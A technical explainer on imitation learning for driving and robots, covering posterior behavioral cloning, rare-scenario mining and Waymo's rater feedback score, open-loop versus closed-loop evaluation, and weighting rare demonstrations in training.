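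Engineers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model writes a group of N answers to the same question and each correct answer gets one fixed reward and each wrong answer a lower one. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 0.16% chance of containing a correct one. Many methods score each answer against its group's average, so if all 16 are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question.

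The policy may also need to play a brilliant move several times before training reliably favours it. AlphaGo's self-play training gave every move credit or blame for the game's final result. If a move raises the chance of winning from 30% to 70%, the player still loses three in ten of the games that contain it, and each loss makes the move less probable.

### Keeping unseen actions possible

If a cloned policy gives an action zero probability, no number of tries will help. Cloning can produce such a policy even when the expert sometimes takes the action. Suppose a driver steers around an obstacle in 5% of cases and brakes in the rest. If the records contain ten cases, there is a 60% chance that all ten show braking, and a policy that fits them exactly will never steer. A neural network seldom outputs exactly zero, but a probability of one in a billion is no better in practice.

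In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove that behavioral cloning can make later training useless. They construct two environments with different best actions. If the demonstrations omit an action that the expert sometimes takes, the cloned policy never takes it either, and the learner cannot find out which environment it is in, however long it practices with that policy. With fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations in this example, at least half of all datasets leave the learner more than ε short of the expert's reward, unless it uses actions that the cloned policy never takes.

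An obvious fix is to have the policy choose at random some fraction of the time. This makes every action possible, but it adds the same noise to situations where the demonstrations clearly show what to do. On a narrow bridge, a single random action may ruin the drive.

Wagenmaker and colleagues show how severe the trade-off between trying random actions and preserving reward can be. In their worst case, a policy that keeps its loss of reward below ε can choose at random at most 32ε of the time. With two actions and an ε of 0.001, the policy may then take one of the expert's actions only 3.2% as often as the expert does, so it needs at least 31 times as many tries to find that action. The problem gets worse with more demonstrations, because random actions reduce the reward of a better cloned policy by more.

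Their method adds variety only where the demonstrations leave doubt about what the expert would do. It starts by treating every possible way the expert might behave as equally likely, then uses the demonstrations to update those odds. If a situation appears T times in the records, the expert took action u in T(u) of them, and there are A possible actions, the average over the updated odds is

(T(u) + 1)/(T + A).

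This is the *posterior* policy. If the expert has always braked in a situation with ten possible actions, and that situation appears twice in the records, the posterior policy gives each of the nine other actions a probability of 8.3%. If the situation appears 1,000 times, each gets 0.1%. Ordinary cloning gives them zero in both cases.

The final policy mixes ordinary cloning with a small share of the posterior policy. With ten actions, ten decisions per episode and 1,000 demonstrations, the posterior policy has a weight of one tenth. If a situation has two records and neither contains a particular action, the final policy chooses that action with a probability of 0.83%, so it needs about 83 attempts to have an even chance of trying it.

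Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture has the same worst-case guarantee on reward as ordinary cloning, up to a constant factor. They also prove that it takes the expert's occasional actions at least about 1/(A + H) times as often as the expert does, ignoring logarithms, where A is the number of actions and H is the horizon. No method with the same guarantee on reward can ensure much more than 1/A of the expert's frequency.

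The method is best suited to rare situations. In a common situation, where thousands of records show the recapture and none show the quiet move, it gives the quiet move almost no extra probability. It also doesn't indicate which unseen actions are good, so that has to be learned through reinforcement learning.

### Results on robots

A robot's actions are continuous, so they can't be counted. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train a set of networks to predict the expert's action, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations. Disagreement among the networks indicates where the data leave the expert's behaviour uncertain. They then train a diffusion policy on the demonstrations, adding random noise to each recorded action in proportion to the disagreement. Both steps use ordinary supervised learning.

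The researchers compared ordinary cloning, their method, and a version that added the same amount of noise everywhere on 16 kitchen tasks in LIBERO. Each policy first practiced each task up to 2,000 times, and the researchers used the successes and failures to train a network that estimates action-values. In the final test, the policy proposed several actions at each step and the robot took the one with the highest estimate.

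| Training method | Success before practice | After 1,000 attempts | After 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with uniform noise | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Posterior behaviour cloning | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The three policies started out about equally good, but the posterior policy improved much more. Uniform noise also helped, although it is a poor repair in the worst case. On three tasks in another simulator, Robomimic, the posterior policy's advantage over ordinary cloning after 2,000 attempts was smaller, at about 13, 8 and 2 percentage points, with the last within the margin of error.

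The researchers also trained a real robot arm on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, followed by 100 practice attempts. Success rose from 3 in 20 to 5 in 20 with ordinary cloning, and from 7 in 20 to 13 in 20 with the new method. On a second task, picking up a banana, the final scores were 10 out of 20 with ordinary cloning and 16 out of 20 with the new method, a difference that could be due to chance with so few trials.

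In a further experiment on a lifting task, the researchers varied which policy collected the practice data and which proposed actions in the final test. When the posterior policy proposed the actions, the success rate was above 81% whichever policy had collected the data. When the ordinary policy proposed them, the success rate was 68% if it had also collected the data, but only 29% if the posterior policy had. The benefit therefore came more from having a wider range of actions to choose from in the final test than from better exploration during practice. AlphaGo's search similarly benefited from a policy that proposed varied moves.

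These experiments measure overall success. They don't show how often the improved policies recovered an action that the expert took but the demonstrations missed.

### New solutions or rare ones made common

How much coverage matters in language models depends on what reinforcement learning can add. One view is that it mainly raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce, and the other is that it can teach the model new ways to reason. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still under debate, with papers from 2025 on both sides.

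Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is correct. Reinforcement learning usually raises pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. If the original model (the *base model*) matches or beats the trained model when both get hundreds of attempts, that suggests the base model could already produce the solutions and training made them more frequent. Evidence that training added something new would be the trained model solving problems that the base model fails on no matter how many attempts it gets.

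Ordinary changes in probability can produce both patterns. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time, then after training always solve the first and never the second. Its average pass@1 would rise from 5% to 50%, but its average pass@256 would fall from almost 100% to 50%. This can happen if the training samples contain no correct answers to the second problem and the probability shifts to other answers.

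Failing to find a solution in the base model is also weaker evidence than it looks that training created it. If the model produces a correct answer once in 1,000 tries, a researcher who samples 16 answers will find none 98% of the time, so the solution would look new after training. Another researcher who samples 10,000 would almost certainly find it and conclude that training only made it more common. No finite sample can prove that a solution's probability is exactly zero, though a probability of one in a trillion is practically the same as zero.

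*What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports a more direct test. The researchers let the base model write its own answers to mathematics problems but replaced a small number of its tokens (words or parts of words) with choices based on the trained model. These replacements preserved most of the trained model's gain in accuracy. In one example, the base model got the wrong answer because it overlooked an overlap between two families of solutions. The trained model and the base model with replaced tokens both checked for the overlap and got the right answer.

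The altered base model also had a higher pass@256 than the fully trained one. Training had made the model's answers much more alike. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 16 answers from the trained model had on average 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model. The gain in accuracy apparently did not require most of that uniformity.

This result partly supports both views. The base model could already write most of a correct solution, which supports the view that training brings out existing abilities. But it would not normally have made the few replacement choices, which changed the outcome. These choices resemble decisive actions in a game, and they would barely affect the average agreement between the two models.

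AlphaZero clearly shows that reinforcement learning can go beyond human demonstrations, since it had none. But it could search ahead and play 44 million training games, each with an exact score. A language model that only samples whole answers, or a robot that can make only 100 attempts, depends much more on what its initial policy already does.

### Recording the reasons as well as the action

Another way to supply the missing calculation is to write some of it down. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds written reasoning to 20,000 recorded 20-second clips of unusual driving situations from several American cities. Spatial annotations describe where other road users are and how they are moving, and decision annotations explain why the car did what it did. Counterfactual annotations label other actions the car could have taken as safe, suboptimal or unsafe, which is a rough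 version of the action-values in ChessBench.

To test whether this helps, they trained several versions of a driving model with the same design, clips and recorded paths, changing only the reasoning annotations. The model planned the car's path for the next five seconds without writing out any reasoning. The planning score, which runs from 0 to 100, is the product of a score for avoiding collisions, a score for staying on the drivable area, and a weighted average of similarity to the human driver (50%), progress (30%) and comfort (20%).

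| Reasoning used in training | Planning score | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.98 | 1.94 m |
| Spatial | 70.64 | 1.60 m |
| Decision | 70.91 | 1.68 m |
| Decision and counterfactual | 72.04 | 1.61 m |
| All three | 73.09 | 1.56 m |

Spatial and decision reasoning each helped alone, and all three types together raised the score by about 8 points. Judging from the component scores, about half of this gain came from fewer collisions and fewer departures from the road, and most of the rest from driving more like the human. Adding the counterfactual labels to the decision labels raised the score by only 1.1 points. A label with three levels carries much less information than Stockfish's estimates, and people or models had to assign it without seeing what would have happened.

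The benefit came from training on the reasoning. Huang and colleagues also trained a version that wrote out its decision and reasons before planning the path. It scored 70.23, slightly below the 70.91 of the version that trained on the same type of reasoning but didn't write it out, and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. At motorway speed, a car travels about 50 metres in 1.7 seconds. Search helps AlphaGo because each simulation tests what a move leads to. Writing an explanation involves no such test, which may be why it didn't improve the score here.

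Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than the drivers, wrote the decision annotations after receiving the path the car went on to take, and human experts then checked them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations can suffer from hindsight and may not reflect what the driver was thinking. Before any corrections, the experts agreed with Gemini's decision annotations 85% of the time and with its counterfactual annotations 76% of the time. If a driver braked because of something the cameras missed, the annotation would give a plausible but wrong reason, and the driving model would learn from it.

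NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 also combines written reasoning with path planning for unusual situations. Huang and colleagues tested a later version, Alpamayo-1.5, without training it on their data, and it scored 50.45. Alpamayo-1.5 and DiffusionDrive, a planner trained on the new clips, both scored roughly 90 out of 100 on collisions. The largest gap was in similarity to the human driver, where Alpamayo-1.5 scored 34 and DiffusionDrive scored 52. These results show that the model's driving did not transfer well to the new benchmark, but they don't measure how much reasoning contributes to Alpamayo, because the test included no version without reasoning.

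All these planning scores come from recordings, so the other road users repeat what they did on the day, whatever the model plans. If the model plans to pull out in front of a van, the van doesn't brake. The model also doesn't have to recover from its own mistakes, because each test covers a single five-second plan. The 8-point gain therefore shows that reasoning annotations help a model choose a better path from a situation the human driver reached. Showing whether the car also gets through the rest of the drive more safely would require a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions affect what happens next.

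## Finding rare cases in records and testing on them

A fleet that has driven millions of miles has probably recorded mattresses on the road, falling cyclists and police officers waving traffic through a red light. To train on these cases or test a policy on them, an engineer first has to find them among years of uneventful driving.

### Searching a log

The simplest method is to write rules that search the output of software that tracks cars, people and lanes in a recording. A rule can flag every moment when another car swerves into the lane ahead. Rules take little computing power, and it's easy to see why a rule flagged a clip. But someone has to think of the case in advance, and the tracking software has to recognise the objects involved. A detector that wasn't trained on mattresses may miss one. A model that handles both images and text helps here, because an engineer can use it to search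 for "furniture on the road".

Another method looks for uncertainty by training several policies on different samples of the data and flagging the moments where their predictions disagree. Wagenmaker and colleagues used the same signal to decide where to add variety. This method doesn't require anyone to name the rare cases beforehand. However, policies also disagree about choices that hardly matter, such as the exact speed on an empty road, and they can all confidently make the same mistake. A search for uncertain positions would probably have missed many of the puzzles that ChessMimic got confidently wrong.

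People judge clips better than any of these methods but are too slow to watch everything, so they usually review what the software flags.

### How Waymo selected its clips

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, the robotaxi company, used rules, a language model and human review to build a public dataset of 4,021 unusual driving clips, each 20 seconds long. Waymo's software had already labelled the objects, lanes and movements in its recordings, and the researchers wrote rules over those labels to find situations such as cyclists losing control or a construction zone closing the planned route. For a category called Spotlight, they used Google's Gemini model to search for unusual objects and picked difficult scenes by hand. The dataset has 11 types of scenario, including one for everything that fits no other category.

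In a case study of 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for a public competition on the dataset, gives 0.003%, but the mileage supports 0.03%.

The reviewers removed false alarms, but they couldn't find the relevant miles the search had missed, because nobody watched the 99.9% of miles it didn't flag. Checking a random sample of those would be slow. If the search missed as many relevant miles as it found, reviewers would have to watch 10,000 unflagged miles to find about three.

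Xu and colleagues also had Gemini rate the rarity of scenes in several public datasets, and their own dataset scored much higher than the others. Gemini had helped choose some of the clips in their dataset, so this check is not fully independent.

In each clip, labellers then chose the moment when the critical event became visible and the car had just begun to respond, so the test takes place at the decision that matters. But a policy that receives the car's recent speed may get a hint from the car starting to brake, which is the kind of shortcut that causes the copycat problem.

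### Why distance from the recorded path misleads

The usual way to score a planned path is to measure its average distance from the path the car took. Suppose a mattress lies in the middle of the lane and the recorded driver passes 2 metres to the left of its centre. A planned path that passes 2 metres to the right is 4 metres from the recorded path at that point. A path straight over the middle of the mattress is only 2 metres away, so it gets the better score.

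This matters less on an ordinary stretch of road, because most sensible plans there are close together. In an emergency, there may be several good responses far apart, with bad ones in between.

### The rater feedback score

Waymo's alternative compares the plan with three paths that people have rated. A motion model generates up to 64 paths for the critical moment, software narrows them to fewer than about 12, and a rater picks three, including at least one good one. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. The rater can deduct more when a path has several faults.

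If a plan stays close enough to a rated path, it receives that path's score, s. Otherwise the score falls off quickly:

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0).

Here d is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, using the larger of the forward and sideways ratios. At speeds above 11 metres a second, the permitted distances are 4 metres forward and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. At very low speeds they are half as large. Xu and colleagues take the best score over the three rated paths, average the results at three and five seconds, and raise any result below 4 to 4.

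Suppose a path is rated 10, and a fast-moving car's plan is 1.2 metres to the side of it after three seconds and 1.5 metres after five. The first distance is 20% over the limit and scores 6.3, while the second is within the limit and scores 10. The plan's score is 8.2.

A supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026) checks the ratings in a simulator. The researchers made the car follow the rated paths while other road users reacted, then measured collisions, progress and departures from the road. The rater score picked the same best path as these measurements 82% of the time, compared with 51% for average distance. This supports the raters' judgement of fixed paths, but it doesn't test the formula for plans that lie between those paths, or a policy that replans as it drives.

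The score is less informative about how bad an error is. A collision and a slow reaction get the same standard deduction, and because the score has a floor of 4, a plan that hits a pedestrian can score the same as one that takes a wrong turn.

### How current systems score

Seo and Joa (2026) report the best published result on Waymo's hidden test set, 8.135, in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* They added a controller to NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 that adjusts how strongly the model's written reasoning affects its path. In *GGDriver*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report 8.110 for a smaller planner without a language model. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboard remains open.

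Progress looks slow from these numbers, but there may be little room left to improve. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leader of the 2025 competition, which scored 7.99. The paper reports that the recorded car's own path scored only 8.13 on the validation clips, the set with published ratings. An early version of the model scored 8.12 on those clips and 7.91 on the hidden test, so scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable.

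Seo and Joa's system reached 8.30 on 358 of the 479 validation clips. This doesn't show that it drives better than the recorded car, since the score covers one five-second plan per clip. Both teams also used some of the validation ratings to train their systems to score well. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that such training can overfit to a metric's thresholds, and that ratings depend on the instructions given to raters.

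The official score averages over the 11 scenario types, so common types can't outweigh rare ones as they do in an ordinary average, but it can still hide a weakness. *DriveMA* (2026) compiled the results in the table, which shows the hand-picked Spotlight scenes separately. This leaderboard measures distance from the highest-rated path instead of the recorded one.

| Planner | Overall score | Spotlight score | Average distance over 5 seconds |
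|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.543 | 6.670 | 2.81 m |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 | 6.414 | 2.89 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 7.094 | 3.57 m |
| RAP | 8.043 | 7.204 | 2.65 m |

DiffusionLTF scores higher than Swin-Trajectory overall but lower on Spotlight, so an engineer choosing by overall score would get the planner that is weaker on the hardest scenes. FROST-Drive has by far the largest average distance but still outscores two of the other planners.

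### A rarity score computed from text

Instead of defining categories, an engineer can describe every moment in words and look for unusual descriptions. Gorgülü, Dağ and colleagues (2026), in *TaCarla*, did this for 2.85 million frames from the CARLA driving simulator. Their software writes a description of each scene from the simulator's labels. The rarity of a description W is

rarity(W) = (1/|W|) × Σ log[(1 + N)/(1 + n(w))],

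where the sum runs over the words w in the description, |W| is the number of words, N is the number of sentences in the whole collection, and n(w) is the number that contain w. The researchers then rescale the results so that the most ordinary description scores 0 and the rarest scores 1.

In a collection of a million sentences, a word that appears in all of them adds nothing to a description's rarity, and a word that appears in 1,000 adds about 6.9 before averaging over the description's words. A ten-word description with one of these rarer words and nine universal ones therefore has a rarity of 0.69 before rescaling. Adding ten more universal words halves this to 0.35, although the event is the same.

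The score measures how unusual the wording is, which is a poor guide to whether the choice of action matters. An ambulance parked across the street adds a rare word to the description even if the car can drive on. "The car ahead is slowing down" contains only common words, even in the rare case when the driver has half a second to brake. Because the formula treats each word separately, it also misses rare combinations of common words. The labels cover only seven types of object, so the descriptions can't mention others, such as a mattress.

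Chess puzzles are a better test in this respect because an engine can confirm that only one move works. A search of driving records would ideally use a criticality score, which estimates how much the choice of action matters. Engineers can also use this score to weight training examples.

The text score may still help to remove the most ordinary frames. Gorgülü and colleagues trained a planner called PlanT with and without the frames that scored 0. Leaving them out raised PlanT's driving score on simulated routes from 52.95 to 59.25. PlanT completed about the same share of each route either way, so the gain came from fewer infractions. This gives some support for discarding ordinary frames, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring frames contain decisive choices.

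### Recorded tests and closed-loop tests

WOD-E2E and nuReasoning are both *open-loop* tests, which use recorded data and score a planned path without driving it. In a closed-loop test, the policy also has to deal with the results of its own errors. Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop test because simulating realistic camera images was too expensive.

Measuring distance from the expert's path can rank policies differently than driving them in simulation. In Gorgülü and colleagues' experiments, the planner Transfuser stayed closer to the expert's path than DiffusionDrive, with an average distance over four seconds of 2.29 metres compared with 2.69. But Transfuser had the lower driving score in simulation, at 17.2 compared with 22.4.

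*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for several planners. Across seven of them, distance from the recorded path correlated only weakly with the closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36, not statistically significant). The planner with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score.

NAVSIM, another benchmark, has an open-loop score that predicted closed-loop results much better. It checks a four-second plan for collisions, departures from the road, progress and comfort, while the surrounding traffic follows its recorded course. Among eight planners, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. But eight is a small sample, and there are exceptions. Sun and colleagues' planner scores 94.2 on NAVSIM, above all eight, yet its closed-loop score of 72.2 would put it behind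 four of them, assuming the same scoring rules.

Seo and Joa varied how strongly the Alpamayo model's written reasoning affected its path, then tested each setting on recorded scenes and in closed-loop simulation.

| Influence of the reasoning | Distance cost compared with normal | Closed-loop scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% lower | 243 of 300 | 21 |
| Half | 10.3% lower | 254 of 300 | 10 |
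| Normal | – | 252 of 300 | 13 |
| Adjusted by the controller | 16.5% lower | 262 of 300 | 7 |

Removing the reasoning brought the plans closer to the recorded paths but led to more collisions. The controller improved both results. Each setting had only one run per scene, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

A closed-loop test also has to weigh different errors against each other. The driving score that Wang and colleagues used multiplies the share of the route completed by 0.5 for each pedestrian hit, 0.6 for each vehicle hit and 0.7 for each red light run. A policy that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian gets 50 out of 100, while one that finishes it, runs two red lights and hits nobody gets 49. The total doesn't show which errors occurred, so a useful report also lists the number of each type.

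### How many trials a rare case needs

If a policy fails in a rare case 10% of the time, its chance of handling n instances without failing is 0.9^n. That chance first drops below 5% at n = 29, so it takes 29 instances without a failure to be 95% confident that the policy fails less than 10% of the time. If the case arises once in every 10,000 drives, collecting 29 instances takes an average of 290,000 drives.

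| Failure rate to rule out | Instances needed with no failures | Average drives needed at one instance per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 590,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 million |

These figures are averages, and an engineer who wants a 95% chance of seeing 29 instances needs about 380,000 drives. Each failure raises the number of instances needed to rule out a 10% failure rate, to 46 after one failure and 61 after two. If the engineer changes the policy in response to a failure, the earlier instances don't count as tests of the new version.

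A 10% failure rate is also a low standard, because it would allow a driver to hit one in every ten pedestrians who step into the road. Ruling out a 1% rate takes ten times as many drives as ruling out a 10% rate.

Curated tests need no new driving because the fleet has already recorded the cases. Once engineers have 29 recorded instances of a case, they can test each new policy on all of them in an afternoon. WOD-E2E has 1,505 test clips, or about 137 for each type of scenario. If each clip were scored pass or fail, passing all 137 would rule out a failure rate above about 2.2% for that type.

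This applies only to the type as a whole. If five of the clips show a cyclist losing control, passing all five is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 45% on that case. The confidence also weakens if engineers keep adjusting a policy until it passes the same clips. Waymo keeps the test ratings hidden and limits each participant to six submissions every 30 days, which slows such tuning.

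### What a curated test can't show

A curated set of clips doesn't preserve how often each case occurs, so the share of clips a policy fails doesn't measure how dangerous the policy is on the road. To estimate that danger, an engineer has to multiply each case's natural frequency by the policy's failure rate on that case and the severity of a failure, then add up the results.

Suppose a test has 100 clips of debris and 100 of pedestrians stepping out. Policy A fails on 10 debris clips and 2 pedestrian clips, and Policy B fails on 2 debris clips and 6 pedestrian clips. B has fewer failures, 8 to A's 12. Now suppose debris appears in 100 of every million drives and a pedestrian steps out in 20, and that hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as harmful as hitting debris. Over a million drives, A's expected harm is 10 + 40 = 50 and B's is 2 + 120 = 122. A is much safer, although it fails on more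 of the test clips.

The frequencies have to come from the original log, so it helps to record how many miles the search covered and how many instances of each case it found. The estimate is still too low if the search missed any instances.

The selection rule also determines which failures a test can reveal. Waymo's rules select clips with unusual surroundings, such as construction, debris or a cyclist in trouble. A policy that sometimes brakes hard on a clear motorway could pass every clip, because no rule selects clear motorways. Rules that depend on software-generated labels also can't find a clip if the software missed the relevant object, so the test may leave out the objects that are hardest to detect.

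Recorded clips also start from positions that the recorded car reached, so searching the log cannot find positions that only a drifting policy would reach.

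## Giving rare demonstrations more weight in training

Once an engineer has found the rare cases in an archive, the easiest way to use them is to give them more weight during training. This requires no new demonstrations and doesn't change how the finished policy is run. The hard part is deciding how much weight each record should get.

### The weighted loss

Weighted cloning gives each record i an importance weight wᵢ and minimises

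L = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the policy's loss on that record. In ordinary cloning, every weight is 1.

Raising a record's weight to 5 has the same effect on this average as storing five copies of the record in the archive. The engineer can also keep the loss unchanged and draw training records at random, choosing record i with probability wᵢ/Σw. The expected loss of a record drawn this way is again L, so all three methods change the policy in the same direction on average.

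Putting the weights in the loss makes training noisier than drawing records by weight. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 records are rare and have a weight of 999 each, that the others have a weight of 1, and that the network trains on batches of 100. If the weights are in the loss, only about one batch in ten contains a rare record, but that record carries about 91% of the batch's weight. If the engineer draws records by weight instead, rare records make up about half of every batch, so the training steps are steadier.

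Weights can also change what the policy is trying to learn. If experts take action u in situation x with frequency p(u | x), and records of that action have weight w(x, u), the policy with the lowest weighted log loss is

π(u | x) = w(x, u)p(u | x) / Σᵥ w(x, v)p(v | x).

Weighting records by situation alone doesn't change the action probabilities the policy should learn in each situation. Extra weight on every record of a mattress in the road helps the policy learn to brake for it, but the target is still whatever the experts did. Likewise, no weighting of situations can raise the target probability of the quiet chess move above 1%. Weighting by action can raise it. If records of the quiet move count 99 times as much as records of the recapture, the best policy plays the quiet move half the time. The same weight on a blunder that 1% of players make would lead the policy to blunder half the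 time.

### Weighting by how unusual the action is

Antonelo, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, set each weight by how rarely the expert took similar actions. They used a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every recorded action and adds the curves up:

ĝ(u) = (1/Nh) Σⱼ K((u − uⱼ)/h).

N is the number of records, K is the bell curve and h sets its width. The estimate ĝ(u) is high where the expert's actions are crowded together and low where they are sparse, and each record gets a weight of 1/ĝ(uᵢ). Very wide or very narrow curves give nearly equal weights unless many actions are identical, because wide curves blur all the actions together and narrow ones hardly overlap.

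The researchers recorded a rule-based expert on ten routes in one town of the CARLA simulator, about 36 minutes of driving, and trained a policy on eight of them. The policy received a top-down map with the state of the traffic lights, the car's speed and its own previous action. The most common action was driving straight at a steady speed, and the rarest was the short burst of acceleration after a light turned green.

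| Policy | Town | Driving score | Route completed | Red lights run per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | Training town | 81 | 83% | 0.39 |
| Weighted cloning | Training town | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| Ordinary cloning | New town | 34 | 53% | 3.08 |
| Weighted cloning | New town | 98 | 100% | 0 |

This is a much better result than Wen and colleagues got. They gave rarer types of action more weight, and their policy did worse than one trained without weighting. One likely reason for the difference is that Antonelo and colleagues' towns had no other cars or pedestrians, so almost every rare action was a turn or a response to a traffic light, and the policy needed all of them. Rare actions in dense traffic are more mixed.

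### Rules for braking and launching

Density weights depend on what the driver is doing in the current frame. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) instead used rules that check the next five seconds of the recording, so a frame can get extra weight before the driver touches the brake.

One set of rules detects braking. These rules cover cases where the car will decelerate at more than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second, decelerate at more than 3 m/s² at any instant, or lose more than 30% of its current speed. The other set detects pulling away from a standstill, accelerating at more than 2.5 m/s², and gaining more than 2 m/s. Each rule has a fixed weight, which is larger for rarer events. A frame's final weight is the product of the largest applicable weight from each set, capped at 15. Frames in which the car will still be waiting at the red light five seconds later get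 no extra weight, which avoids one of the problems with weighting all braking equally.

The researchers then rescale the weights in each batch to average 1. Without this step, large weights would enlarge every training update, much like raising the learning rate.

Hard braking occurred in about 1.5% of the frames and launches from a standstill in about 2.8%. If only the hard-braking frames had the maximum weight of 15, their share of the loss would rise from 1.5% to about 19%.

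Sudhakar and colleagues tested the weights both alone and combined with training the model to output the traffic light's state and the stop line's position. The distances in the table are averages over three seconds.

| Training method | Distance from recorded path, scenes with lights or stop lines | Distance, other scenes | Plans that cross the line on red | Plans that stop on green | Speed error at the stop line |
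|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.274 m | 0.268 m | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.82 m/s |
| Weights only | 0.264 m | 0.259 m | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Light and stop-line training only | 0.255 m | 0.252 m | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.77 m/s |
| Both | 0.247 m | 0.241 m | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.71 m/s |

Weighting alone brought the plans about 3.5% closer to the recorded paths. Adding weighting to the light and stop-line training made the speed at the stop line more accurate but did not reduce the number of plans that crossed on red. The gains are modest and come from an open-loop test with no estimate of random variation between training runs.

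### Rarity, uncertainty and danger compared

Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, compared three signals for choosing which recorded moments to sample more often in training. Guillen-Perez trained the policies on more than 100,000 Waymo driving scenarios and tested them in closed-loop simulation on 1,000 others. The policies learned by offline reinforcement learning, which estimates the values of actions from recordings, with cloning as an additional loss. The results therefore bear only indirectly on pure imitation.

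The action-rarity score is higher for actions in emptier parts of a histogram of the drivers' acceleration and turning. The uncertainty score is the disagreement among five cloned policies, each trained on a different 80% of the data. The third score is a hand-written formula for difficult or dangerous moments, with terms for abrupt movement, distance from the lane centre, closeness to the road edge, vehicles on converging paths and the number of road users nearby.

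| Moments drawn more often | Collisions | Leaves the road | Runs a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, without cloning | 16.0% | 29.5% | 15.0% |
| None, with cloning | 14.0% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| High danger score | 8.0% | 20.5% | 3.5% |
| Rare actions | 6.5% | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| High model uncertainty | 5.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% |

All three signals reduced collisions substantially. It is probably fairer to measure the fall to 5.5% from 14.0% than from the 16.0% the paper emphasises, since the policies with weighted sampling also used the cloning loss. Uncertainty and action rarity differed by only 10 collisions in 1,000 scenarios, which could easily be chance.

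The hand-written score may have done worse because distance from the lane centre and abrupt movement make up 87% of its formula, while converging paths make up only 5%. A car about to be hit from the side might score lower than one changing lanes on an empty road.

Guillen-Perez also tried scoring whole scenarios and drawing all the moments from the high-scoring ones. This led to more collisions (8.5% to 11.5%) and fewer successful drives for all three signals than scoring single moments did. The study needs replication because it has a single author, and its text and appendix differ on the length of training and on whether the cloning loss fades out or grows.

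### Rarity and consequence

None of these weights measures how much the choice of action matters. A density estimate measures how unusual an action is, and uncertainty measures how hard it is to predict. Braking rules come closer, because drivers usually brake hard for a reason. But these rules also give extra weight to a driver who brakes late through inattention.

Weighting demonstrations by rarity can have the opposite effect of weighting them by consequence. Stopping at a red light is common but decisive, so a rarity weight lowers its influence when a consequence weight would raise it. Weaving slightly on an empty road is rare but hardly matters, so a rarity weight raises its influence when a consequence weight would lower it.

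Rarity weights and consequence weights differ most for actions that few players choose. Suppose that 1% of players find a move that raises their chance of winning by 60 percentage points compared with the usual recapture, and another 1% play a move that lowers it by 60 points. Rarity weights treat the two moves alike. A consequence weight might multiply the first move's influence by 100 and divide the second's by 100. The policy that best fits the weighted data would then play the winning move about half the time and the losing one about once in 20,000 turns.

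A chess engine can supply the action-values for such weights. In driving, an engineer would need a reliable simulator or a learned estimate of the action-values, and errors in that estimate would make the weights less accurate.

### Why high loss is a poor guide

Giving more weight to records on which the policy has a high loss can emphasize actions it has not yet learned, but also actions nobody could have predicted.

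Suppose that drivers pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and both are safe. No policy can get an average log loss below 0.69 on these records. Suppose a policy has reached that minimum, and its loss on braking for pedestrians is 0.30 but could fall to 0.02 with more training. Weighting by loss would favour the obstacle records, although the policy has nothing left to learn from them. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss gives 0 for the obstacle and 0.28 for the pedestrians, which is a much better guide to where extra weight could help.

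Weighting by loss would also favour recording errors, a risk that Wen and colleagues noted in their own method.

### Measuring each behaviour against its best achievable loss

Parekh and colleagues compared several ways to weight each behaviour in a set of robot demonstrations. The simplest gives every behaviour the same total weight, whatever its share of the data. This suits behaviours that are equally hard to learn and need equal precision. Their counterexample is a robot that must drop one ball into a large bin and throw another at a moving target. Throwing takes more training and tolerates less error, so it should get more weight.

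The other methods adjust the weights during training. Let Lᵢ be the policy's loss on behaviour i and Bᵢ a target for that loss. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Raise the weight of each behaviour whose excess loss, Lᵢ − Bᵢ, is above the average, and lower the weights of the others.
2. Update the policy to reduce the weighted loss.

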